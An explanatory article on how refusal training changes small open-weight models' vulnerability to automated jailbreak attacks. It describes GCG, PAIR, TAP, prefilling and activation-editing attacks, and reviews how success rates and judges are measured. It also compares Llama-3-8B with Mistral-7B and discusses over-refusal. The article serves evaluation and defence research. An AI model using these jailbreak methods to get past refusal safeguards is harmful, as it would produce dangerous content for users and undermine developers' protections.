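# How refusal training changes the vulnerability of small open models to automated attacks

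## Refusal training and the attacks used to test it

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for malicious code or help with fraud. An automated attack is a program that searches for an input, or an intervention in the running model, that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers run these attacks to find out how much protection the training gives.

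Much of this work uses small open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Two of the most commonly tested are Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in April 2024, and Mistral-7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023. The numbers in the names refer to their roughly 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Both models are old for the field and far weaker than current commercial systems, but new experiments still use them. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), for instance, includes Llama-3-8B-Instruct among its targets.

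### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings that are often whole words or parts of words. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 of them, and on a sample of English one token covers 3.94 characters on average, according to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

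p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A standard chat model generates each token based on the prompt and the reply so far. It produces refusals the same way, when the tokens of a refusal are likely, and has no separate mechanism for refusing. Several of the attacks below shift those probabilities at the start of the reply.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text (about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3) by adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections in the network. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text instead of answering requests, and it has not yet been trained to refuse any. Post-training then turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind with "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name. Refusal training is one part of post-training, mixed in with training for conversation,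 mathematics and code.

### What signal teaches refusal at each stage

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) give the most complete public account of such a pipeline in *Tülu 3*. They released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for a family of models built on Llama 3.1 base models. Their pipeline has three training stages, and the training signal that affects refusal changes from stage to stage.

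In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects pairs of prompts and good replies and trains the model to predict the replies token by token, much as in pretraining. For a harmful prompt, the good reply is a refusal, which the model learns to imitate. Lambert and colleagues used about 939,000 prompts at this stage. About 111,000 of them came from three datasets on safety and non-compliance, which contain both harmful and harmless prompts. When they left those datasets out, the 8B model's average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed. In this recipe, a developer can therefore add or remove a good part of the refusal behaviour by including or omitting these datasets.

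Models trained to imitate refusals also start to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. This well-known side effect is called over-refusal. Meta's researchers measured it in *Llama 2* (2023), where the rate rose as they mixed in more safety data. For Llama 3, they added "borderline" prompts, which look like harmful requests but deserve a helpful answer. They also found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than its quantity.

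The second stage is preference optimisation, most often by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example now holds a prompt x and two replies, a chosen one c and a rejected one r. DPO adjusts the model to maximise

log σ( β log( p(c | x) / p₀(c | x) ) − β log( p(r | x) / p₀(r | x) ) )

Here p₀ is the model before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The objective grows when the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. For a harmful prompt, the refusal is the chosen reply and the compliant answer is the rejected one. For a borderline prompt, the developer can reverse the two, so that the model learns from comparing a good reply with a bad one, whereas SFT gave it only an example to copy. Meta included both kinds of prompt in the preference data for Llama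 3 and found that training was most effective when the two replies in a pair differed sharply in content.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates replies and receives a score for each. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on people's preferences between replies. Llama 2 had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, so refusing a harmful prompt could earn a high safety score. Tülu 3 instead uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a fixed rule checks whether the reply is correct. Its training prompts are mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo, another open model family, followed the same recipe. The RLVR score does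 not reward refusals, so any refusal behaviour the model has after this stage carried over from earlier ones.

A model's safety score can fall in the training stages that follow SFT. The 8B Tülu model's safety average was 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR, while its score on school mathematics rose from 76.2 to 87.6 over the same stages. Safety fell at the DPO stage even though the preference data included tens of thousands of safety prompts. The 70B model's safety average also fell, from 94.4 to 89.0 and then 88.3. Developers normally release the final checkpoint, which had the lowest safety score at both sizes.

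### What an automated attack searches for

Companies first tested refusals by having people try to talk a model into misbehaving. This finds real weaknesses but scales poorly, so researchers turned to automated attacks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) gave the field a common test bed of 510 harmful behaviours and used it to compare 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. In *HarmBench*, an attack method takes a description of a harmful behaviour and generates test cases meant to elicit it from a target model. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which a judge, usually another language model, decides that the target complied.

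Papers usually sort attacks by access. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the area, gives the three standard labels. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A grey-box attacker also gets limited signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and a white-box attacker has the parameters, architecture and gradients. These labels are useful, but they don't separate the access needed to *find* an attack from the access needed to *use* it. Some attacks need the model's weights to search for a piece of text, which anyone can then paste into a chat window. The benchmark in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes such text for this reason, although its threat model is otherwise black-box.

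A clearer distinction is between prompt attacks, which change only the text sent to the model, and attacks with internal access, which change how the model is run. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) formally define much the same distinction. They count an input as admissible only if a user could produce it by typing a string. This excludes the control tokens that mark where one speaker's turn ends and another's begins. They found that even widely used attack software often fails to filter out these tokens.

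The simplest prompt attacks use a fixed list of prewritten rewordings, such as wrapping a harmful request in role play or obscuring its intent. A program applies these rewordings to each request in turn and tries nothing outside the list. The attacker only needs to be able to send requests to the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that picks a rewording at random at each step and applies it to the original request, so earlier failures don't affect later attempts.

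PAIR uses a second language model as the attacker. This model receives the current prompt, the target's reply and a judgment of whether the attempt worked, then writes a new prompt. The loop repeats until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. TAP, a related method, generates several variants at once, has an evaluator model score them and discards the weak ones before continuing. Both methods search for prompts in ordinary, readable language. They need query access to the target and a second model to do the rewriting, but no knowledge of the target's internals.

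GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a run of tokens to the request and alters them step by step to make the model more likely to open its reply with words of agreement. If t is such an opening, GCG tries to minimise −log p(t | x), where x is the request with the added tokens. It chooses promising substitutions using gradients, which measure how much a small change at each position would change that quantity, then runs the model on a batch of candidates and keeps the best. The resulting text is often gibberish to a human reader. GCG needs the weights of some model to compute the gradients, but not necessarily those of the model under attack, since text found on one model sometimes works on another. Its objective is only a stand-in for what the attacker wants. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model can open with agreement and still go on to give a safe answer.

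Some attacks fall between these methods because they use token probabilities but not gradients. They guide the search by how likely the target model is to begin its reply in the desired way, so they require a model whose operator exposes those probabilities.

Attacks with internal access do not have to rely on the prompt to get the model to comply. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the reply and lets the model continue. Each token depends on those before it, so the model continues from an opening it might never have produced itself. The attacker may need to search for little more than a suitable opening. Prefilling exposes a weakness called shallow alignment, in which refusal training has changed mainly the first few tokens of a reply.

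Other attacks of this class change the values that the network computes and leave the prompt as it was. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and between layers it represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The attacker searches for a change to these numbers that suppresses refusal. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on defences, classes both these interventions and gradient attacks as white-box. An attacker can use the text that GCG produces against a system they do not control, but editing internal values works only where they run the model.

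### What open weights allow

Anyone attacking an open-weight model can run it themselves. A company that offers a model over the internet can put a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) before every conversation, set how the software samples tokens, filter inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Someone who has downloaded Llama-3-8B has all of these controls.

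Test settings can substantially change an attack's measured success rate. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the system message from the model's recommended format and on 47% without it. Other researchers have shown that sampling many replies to an unchanged prompt is sometimes enough to get a harmful one, so a test that checks only a single greedy reply can make a model seem safer than it is.

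External filters offer little help once the weights are public. Meta released a classifier, Llama Guard 3, alongside the Llama 3.1 models to screen requests and replies, but users can leave it out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable. They add that users can retrain the model itself, that thousands of openly shared text models have had their safeguards deliberately removed, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. The developer also cannot repair the damage afterwards. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the earlier version, which is impossible for copies already on other people's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the same difficulties.

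This limits what refusal training can achieve for these models, since it can at most delay a determined person with some skill and a graphics card. It matters more against people who use a model as it comes, and in products where a company runs an open model on its own servers and lets customers send only text. In such products, the operator controls the system prompt and the filters, and prompt attacks are the main worry. For researchers, openness is the main attraction of small models, because it lets them compare a base model with its fine-tuned versions, compute gradients, fix every setting and repeat the experiment.

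### Refusing a plain request and refusing under attack

How often a model refuses undisguised harmful requests can be very different from how often it refuses when a program is searching for a way around its refusals. People often treat the two as one question about whether the model is safe.

Plain refusal is easy to teach, even to a small model. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with as few as 256 safety examples. The resulting models complied with 2% to 3% of the requests in AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts, and with 2% to 6% in a second set. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning blocks more than 95% of the prompts in unsafe-prompt benchmarks. Because safety-tuned models score so close to the maximum, such tests hardly distinguish one model from another.

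Scores on plain harmful requests can also hide over-refusal. When the example replies in *Refuse without Refusal* consisted only of a statement of refusal, increasing the number of examples from 256 to 1,024 left compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests close to zero. But compliance with XSTest's harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 48% to 24%. When the replies gave only a reason, without the statement, compliance with these harmless requests was 71% with either number of examples. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on plain harmful requests, so an evaluation also needs to measure over-refusal.

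Getting a model to refuse under attack is much harder. The SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B had the highest average safety score among the similarly sized models that Lambert and colleagues compared. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the same checkpoint on 200 HarmBench behaviours, with ten queries allowed per behaviour. Fixed rewordings succeeded on 50% of the behaviours, PAIR on 42% and GCG on 31%. Training had still lowered the success rates, since all three attacks reached 100% on the base model.

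Large, recent models can have this gap too. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of flagship commercial models against combinations of more than 60 common attack techniques, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological and similar weapons. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted everything the testers tried, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were vulnerable to numerous attacks that each worked across many requests.

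Attack success rates also need to be compared with how often the model complies with the same requests undisguised. An attack with a 40% success rate has added little if the model already complies with 30% of plain requests, but if the model refuses nearly all of them, the attack has overcome refusals the model would otherwise have made. HarmBench therefore includes the unmodified request, called Direct Request, as one of its 18 methods. The comparison is especially important for models with weak refusal training, where a high success rate may reflect the weak training more than the strength of the attack.

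## What an attack success rate measures

The success rates given so far, such as PAIR's 42% against a Tülu 3 8B checkpoint, do not depend on the model alone. They also depend on which requests the testers chose, how they ran the attack and the model, and what their judge counted as a success. For a single harmful behaviour, Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) in HarmBench as

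ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y), summed over i = 1 to N

Here y is the behaviour, such as writing a certain kind of malware. The attack method g generates N test cases, x₁ to x_N. The target model f responds to test case xᵢ with a reply of T tokens, written f_T(xᵢ). The judge c returns 1 if that reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. If an attack generates five test cases and the judge returns 1 for two of the replies, the attack success rate for that behaviour is 40%. Papers usually report the average over all tested behaviours.

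### Requests, reply length and the definition of success

HarmBench contains 400 text behaviours and 110 that involve an image. Half of the text behaviours are short, self-contained requests, a quarter come with a passage of background material, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. Attacks succeed considerably more often on the requests with background material. They succeed less often on the copyright requests, where the judge checks whether the reply contains the protected text itself. Two papers that use HarmBench can therefore report different rates if they use different subsets of it.

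Some test sets also contain requests that a model has little reason to refuse, and a high success rate on these is little evidence about safety. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier benchmark. Models in that benchmark had complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

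The number of requests limits how precise the rate can be. Beyer and colleagues point out that papers sometimes use as few as 40 or 50. Even with 150 requests, if the attack succeeds on 75, the 95% confidence interval around the 50% rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a second model with a rate of 55% might be no more vulnerable than the first.

The reply length T had a large effect on early results. Many early papers used word matching, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens generated could shift the success rate by up to 30% under this measure. A longer reply has more room for a phrase on the list, and a reply that is cut short may end before the model refuses. Mazeika and colleagues fixed T at 512 and replaced word matching with a trained classifier. Beyer and colleagues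 prefer to let the model finish its reply, as it would for a real user.

Word matching also counts useless replies as successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three small open models on 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. It had the highest success rate of the eight under word matching, 96.0%, and the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model graded the content of the replies. The researchers read the final replies from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

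Better judges can still disagree because they apply different definitions. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success, so malware that doesn't run still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its competence, which matters for small models that often get things wrong. StrongREJECT, another common benchmark, asks how useful the reply is. Its judge decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (v) it is, each from 1 to 5:

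score = (1 − r) × (s + v − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0 on StrongREJECT, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both of its scales. Researchers commonly count scores above 0.5 as successes. A vague but compliant answer can therefore count as a success under HarmBench but not under StrongREJECT.

### One attempt, many attempts and many versions

Some attacks produce one final prompt and test one reply to it. Others generate many replies and count the request as a success if any of them passes. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

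1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1% and K = 392, this comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because, in a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, an attack that varied the sampling settings had 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. The first attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. These scores measure different things, so the comparison cannot show which attack is more effective.

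Repeating requests can raise the success rate substantially, even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one reply per request, the judge that graded content found no successes. With 100 replies per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while the researchers estimated about 42% from their own informal reading. An attack that makes 100 attempts should therefore be compared with 100 plain attempts, so that successes due to repeated sampling are not attributed to the attack.

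The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. On the model Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a rewriting attack up to 25 replies per request and an attack based on fictional scenarios only one. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the fictional scenarios. When they allowed each attack at most five replies, the fictional scenarios had the higher rate, 66% compared with 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Attacks allowed the same number of replies can also use different amounts of computation, since some do most of their computation before they query the target.

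Most attacks also come in several versions. PAIR, for instance, needs instructions for the attacking model and a limit on the rounds of rewriting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested nine configurations of PAIR against Mistral-7B-Instruct on 100 HarmBench requests (*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, 2026). The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average was 39.7%. Different instructions worked on different requests, and at least one of the three sets of instructions succeeded on 88%. The researchers call this figure union coverage.

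They then tried 36 configurations of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a code and sends the request in that code. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best configuration succeeded on 17% of requests and the union of all 36 on 43%. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 81% and 100%. Across all five pairs of attack and model tested, the union exceeded the best configuration by 18 to 33 percentage points. Reporting only the best configuration understates what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it overstates how well the attack typically works. But the union allows more attempts per request, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

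An attack's success rate also depends on how the tester runs the model, including settings other than the system message. When Beyer and colleagues kept a system message in place, GCG's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the chat format, the numerical precision of the weights and the filter for forbidden tokens. A difference of ten percentage points between two papers may come from settings like these.

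### Judges that err more on some models than on others

An imperfect judge would do limited harm if it made the same mistakes on every model. Let α be the true success rate. Suppose that the judge correctly flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the harmless ones. With one attempt per request, the expected reported rate is

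reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct an example in which two equally safe systems get different scores, even though the judge is equally accurate on both. Both give harmful replies to 50% of requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but system A scores 46% and system B scores 60%. The formula gives these scores if the judge catches 76% of A's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while the figures for B are 90% and 30%.

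The choice of judge can change the result of a comparison between models. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 comparison by Guan and colleagues of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated judge rated about 88% of o1's responses to harmful requests as safe, and about 79% of Claude's, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Human labelers rated 92% and 90% as safe, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 313 requests.

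Beyer and colleagues also ran the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on more than five million replies from 25 models. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 24% depending on the model, and the gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. Part of the gap comes from StrongREJECT's stricter definition of success. Whatever the cause, fine-tuning the same base model in different ways can change how a judge scores its replies, which makes the effect of refusal training harder to measure.

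### An audit against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how well judges assess the replies that attacks actually produce. The researchers used 100 requests from HarmBench to attack four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. The five attack methods were repeated sampling with the plain request, GCG, a variant of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates as most harmful.

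The StrongREJECT judge screened all the replies, and people then rated those it had flagged as harmful. Their scale ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 and above counting as harmful. As in HarmBench, a willing but incompetent answer could count as harmful. Of the 6,642 replies people rated, the researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272.

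They then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 replies. In this subset, half of the replies for each pair of model and attack were harmful according to the human labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of the large Gemma's.

Moving the threshold between harmful and harmless did not solve the problem. A standard measure of a judge is the probability that it scores a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the judge JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, this probability ranged from 0.48 on the GCG variant to 0.64 on ordinary GCG. Combining several judges didn't help much either, because on some behaviours nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

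The paper appears to swap two percentages when it describes its labels. It reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is only 21.6% of the 6,642 replies. The paper also states that the number of replies falls as the harmfulness rating rises, which fits the counts. If the counts are right, people found only about one in five of the flagged replies harmful.

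These results apply to a deliberately hard selection of replies, since the screening removed most of the clear refusals, which are easy to judge. Judges do much better on a more ordinary mixture. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on 400 human-labelled replies that included refusals. The HarmBench classifier matched the human labels on 88.3% of them, and a version of the StrongREJECT judge on 89.5%.

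A judge can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. Mu also used a set of 330 replies without explicit refusals, of which people had labelled only 73 as successful attacks. One judge reached 85.5% accuracy on this set, compared with 77.9% for labelling every reply a failure, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were successes. Mu's results are compatible with the audit because judges recognise refusals well but have much more trouble with replies that sound willing, and attacks produce many such replies.

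Judge errors inflate the success rate of Best-of-N the most. The audit allowed it up to 10,000 tries per request, and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand would be expected to flag ten in 10,000. In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterwards.

### Correcting the reported rate

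The audit's correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. In a hypothetical example, model A has a reported success rate of 60% and model B has one of 40%. The judge's precision is 0.5 on model A's replies and 0.9 on model B's, so the corrected rates are 30% for A and 36% for B.

- Model A: 60% × 0.5 = 30%
- Model B: 40% × 0.9 = 36%

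Before the correction A looks more vulnerable, and after it B does.

But the correction leaves out the harmful replies that the judge missed. In the formula above, multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, FPR × (1 − α), and leaves TPR × α, which equals the true rate only if the judge catches every harmful reply. If it catches 60% of A's harmful replies and 90% of B's, the true rates are 30% / 0.6 = 50% for A and 36% / 0.9 = 40% for B, and the ranking reverses again. The audit cannot show how many harmful replies the first judge missed, because people labelled only the replies it had flagged.

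Automated judges miss harmful replies often enough to matter. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) checked judges against 596 human-labelled HarmBench replies. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies with 83.5% precision, so it mostly erred by flagging too much. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges mostly erred by missing harmful replies. In the tests behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*, three automated evaluators together matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 attempts but missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

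A reply's style alone can mislead a judge. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 replies as stories while keeping their meaning. Human labels stayed the same, but the share of harmful replies that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before. Training that changes how a model writes could therefore lower the measured attack success rate without making the model's replies safer.

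Precision also depends on how often the model gives harmful replies, which makes it awkward to use for studying refusal training. A judge might catch 95% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, both before and after training. If half of the replies are harmful before training, the reported rate is 50% and the precision is 95%. If training cuts the true rate to 2%, the reported rate falls only to 6.8%, and the precision drops to 28% because most of the flagged replies are now false alarms. Using the earlier precision to correct the trained model's reported rate would give about 6.5%, more than three times the true rate.

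With labels for a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies, researchers can estimate both error rates and rearrange the formula:

α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example of the two equally safe systems, this gives 50% for both. It applies to one attempt per request. When an attack keeps the best of many replies, the labelled sample has to come from the selected replies, because selection favours replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

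### What a test of training has to hold fixed

To measure the effect of refusal training, researchers need two models that differ only in that training. The Tülu 3 experiment that left out the safety datasets comes close, because both versions started from the same base model and shared the rest of their training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct differ in many other ways, so a gap between them cannot be attributed to refusal training alone. A model trained on the same conversations without the refusals is a better comparison than a base model, which lacks all of the post-training.

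Both models should then receive the same requests, with the same system prompt, chat format, sampling method and maximum reply length. The attack should use the same set of configurations, the same limits on attempts and computation, and the same stopping rule on each model. For a method such as GCG, the search has to be run again on each model. If text that GCG found on the model without refusal training fails on the trained model, a new search might still find text that works.

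The judge and its threshold should stay the same too, but researchers have to measure the judge's errors separately on each model and, where possible, for each attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for any new attack or defence. That many can expose a badly misleading judge, but they are too few to show whether a difference of a few points is real.

Compliance with plain requests, the baseline, should be measured over the same number of attempts as the attack, both before and after refusal training. Suppose training lowers an attack's success rate from 90% to 40% and compliance with plain requests from 85% to 5%. The trained model is safer on both measures, but the attack now adds 35 percentage points to the baseline, up from 5. The attack's success rate alone would show the improvement but not how much of the new refusal behaviour the attack can undo.

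## Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B under the same attacks

Researchers often test Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct side by side. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested both models with plain harmful requests and nine attacks. They used the unmodified models as baselines for a new defence and labelled them "refusal trained". Meta's account of how it trained Llama 3 supports that label, but Mistral AI's account of its own model does not.

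### What the makers reported about safety training

Meta (2024) described several rounds of safety work when it released Llama 3. The company trained the model on examples of safe and helpful replies to risky prompts, then on people's ratings of which replies were better and safer. Experts inside and outside Meta tried to make the model misbehave, and the company repeated its tests after each round of fixes. Meta's model card lists more than 10 million human-annotated examples in the fine-tuning data but does not give the share that concerned safety.

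Meta also tried to reduce over-refusal because developers had complained about it in Llama 2. In the model card, Meta warns that some risks probably remain and that developers should add their own safeguards.

Mistral AI presented its chat model as a quick demonstration that the base model was easy to fine-tune. In its release announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company said it had trained the chat model on public instruction datasets with "no proprietary data" and warned that the model had no "moderation mechanism". 404 Media found from an archived copy of the page that the company had added this warning after the researcher Paul Röttger publicised harmful replies from the model. Zou and colleagues tested the second version, v0.2. Mistral AI repeated the warning in its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2*.

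The phrase "moderation mechanism" is vague and could refer to an external filter. Public instruction datasets may also contain some refusals, even if nobody chose the datasets for that purpose. But Mistral AI did not describe any safety training for the model. Zou and colleagues write in an appendix that Mistral-7B "is not trained with refusal mechanisms", which contradicts the heading in their main table.

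Mistral AI instead offered an optional system prompt, a four-sentence instruction to take care and avoid harmful content. *Mistral 7B*, a technical paper by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), reported that the first version of the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in a test when given this prompt. With the prompt, its score on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. The company later made the same text an optional setting for its hosted models, according to its *Safe Prompt* documentation.

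The model could therefore recognise many harmful requests and decline them when a prompt told it to. This is limited evidence of protection, because the 175 requests involved no automated search and anyone running the model can leave that prompt out.

Zou and colleagues found that Llama complied with 12.4% of plain requests from HarmBench and Mistral with 57.8%. Mistral's other replies may not all have been refusals, because a reply that misses the point also doesn't count as compliance. Even so, Mistral seems to have had some tendency to refuse, though much weaker than Llama's.

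Llama refused 2.2% of 500 harmless English requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, and Mistral refused 2.0%, so Llama's lower rate did not come from refusing everything. The test used a keyword search to identify refusals, and its requests were not chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones, so it could miss the kind of over-refusal that XSTest measures.

"Refusal-trained" is a fair description of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, "instruction-tuned" is more accurate.

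### Results by type of access

Six of the nine attacks change only the text sent to the model. The manual attack uses prompts people wrote to get around refusals. AutoDAN starts from such prompts and repeatedly recombines and rewrites them, keeping the versions that make an agreeing reply more likely. TAP-T reuses prompts that the TAP method found against a different model. PAIR and GCG search for prompts as described earlier, and the multilingual attack translates each request into six languages.

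The other three attacks need internal access. For prefilling, Zou and colleagues began each reply with a generic statement of agreement that restated the request. The input embedding attack has the same goal as GCG but adjusts the lists of numbers that represent the added tokens. These numbers don't have to match any real token, so nobody could type the result. The representation attack changes values between the model's layers, along directions the researchers found by comparing harmful and harmless prompts.

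Zou and colleagues scored the replies with the HarmBench classifier and checked its labels by hand. The table gives their attack success rates for the two unmodified models, with separate means for each type of access.

| Attack | Type | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Plain request | 57.8% | 12.4% |
| Manual | Prompt | 77.4% | 8.3% |
| AutoDAN | Prompt | 93.4% | 3.7% |
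| TAP-T | Prompt | 85.8% | 17.4% |
| PAIR | Prompt | 69.5% | 18.7% |
| GCG | Prompt | 88.7% | 44.5% |
| Multilingual | Prompt | 34.1% | 19.3% |
| Prefilling | Internal access | 95.0% | 84.9% |
| Input embedding | Internal access | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Representation | Internal access | 73.7% | 91.2% |
| **Mean of six prompt attacks** | | **74.8%** | **18.7%** |
| **Mean of three attacks with internal access** | | **86.9%** | **85.5%** |
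| **Average reported in the paper** | | **76.7%** | **38.1%** |

Against the prompt attacks, Llama's mean success rate is 56 percentage points lower than Mistral's. Against the attacks with internal access, the difference is about one point. The overall averages hide this split because they combine one row for plain requests, six for prompt attacks and three for internal access:

- Mistral: 0.1 × 57.8 + 0.6 × 74.8 + 0.3 × 86.9 = 76.7
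- Llama: 0.1 × 12.4 + 0.6 × 18.7 + 0.3 × 85.5 = 38.1

The three attacks with internal access account for about two-thirds of Llama's average, compared with one-third of Mistral's. The averages therefore depend on the mix of attacks. If the researchers had used three prompt attacks and six attacks with internal access, and the mean for each type had stayed the same, Llama's average would have been about 58% and Mistral's about 80%.

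An attacker can choose the method that works best, so an average understates what an attacker can do. The most successful prompt attack in the table succeeded on 93.4% of requests to Mistral and 44.5% of requests to Llama. Someone who runs Llama on their own computer could instead use prefilling, which succeeded on 84.9% of requests without any search. Zou and colleagues add that a prefilled opening written for the specific request can work better than the generic one they used.

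### What the attacks added to plain requests

Two of the prompt attacks lowered Llama's compliance, from 12.4% with the plain request to 8.3% with the manual prompts and 3.7% with AutoDAN. On Mistral, the same two attacks raised compliance by about 20 and 36 percentage points, respectively. Meta's training may have taught Llama to treat the wording of familiar attacks as a warning sign, but Zou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

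GCG added almost the same amount to both rates, 32 points on Llama and 31 on Mistral. But Llama had many more refusals to overcome. If every request that worked in plain form also worked under GCG, the attack succeeded on this share of the remaining requests:

- Mistral: (88.7 − 57.8) / (100 − 57.8) = 73%
- Llama: (44.5 − 12.4) / (100 − 12.4) = 37%

Llama kept most of its protection on plain requests under GCG, while Mistral lost most of its protection. The same calculation for prefilling gives 88% for Mistral and 83% for Llama.

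Unlike the other prompt attacks, the multilingual attack reduced Mistral's compliance, from 57.8% to 34.1%. Mistral complied with 50.7% of requests in Mandarin, Italian and Ukrainian alike, but with 31.2% in Thai, 14.5% in Guarani and 6.6% in Zulu. The low rates probably reflect Mistral's poor command of the last three languages more than stronger refusals. Earlier researchers had found that attacks succeeded more often in rarer languages, and Zou and colleagues did not explain the disagreement.

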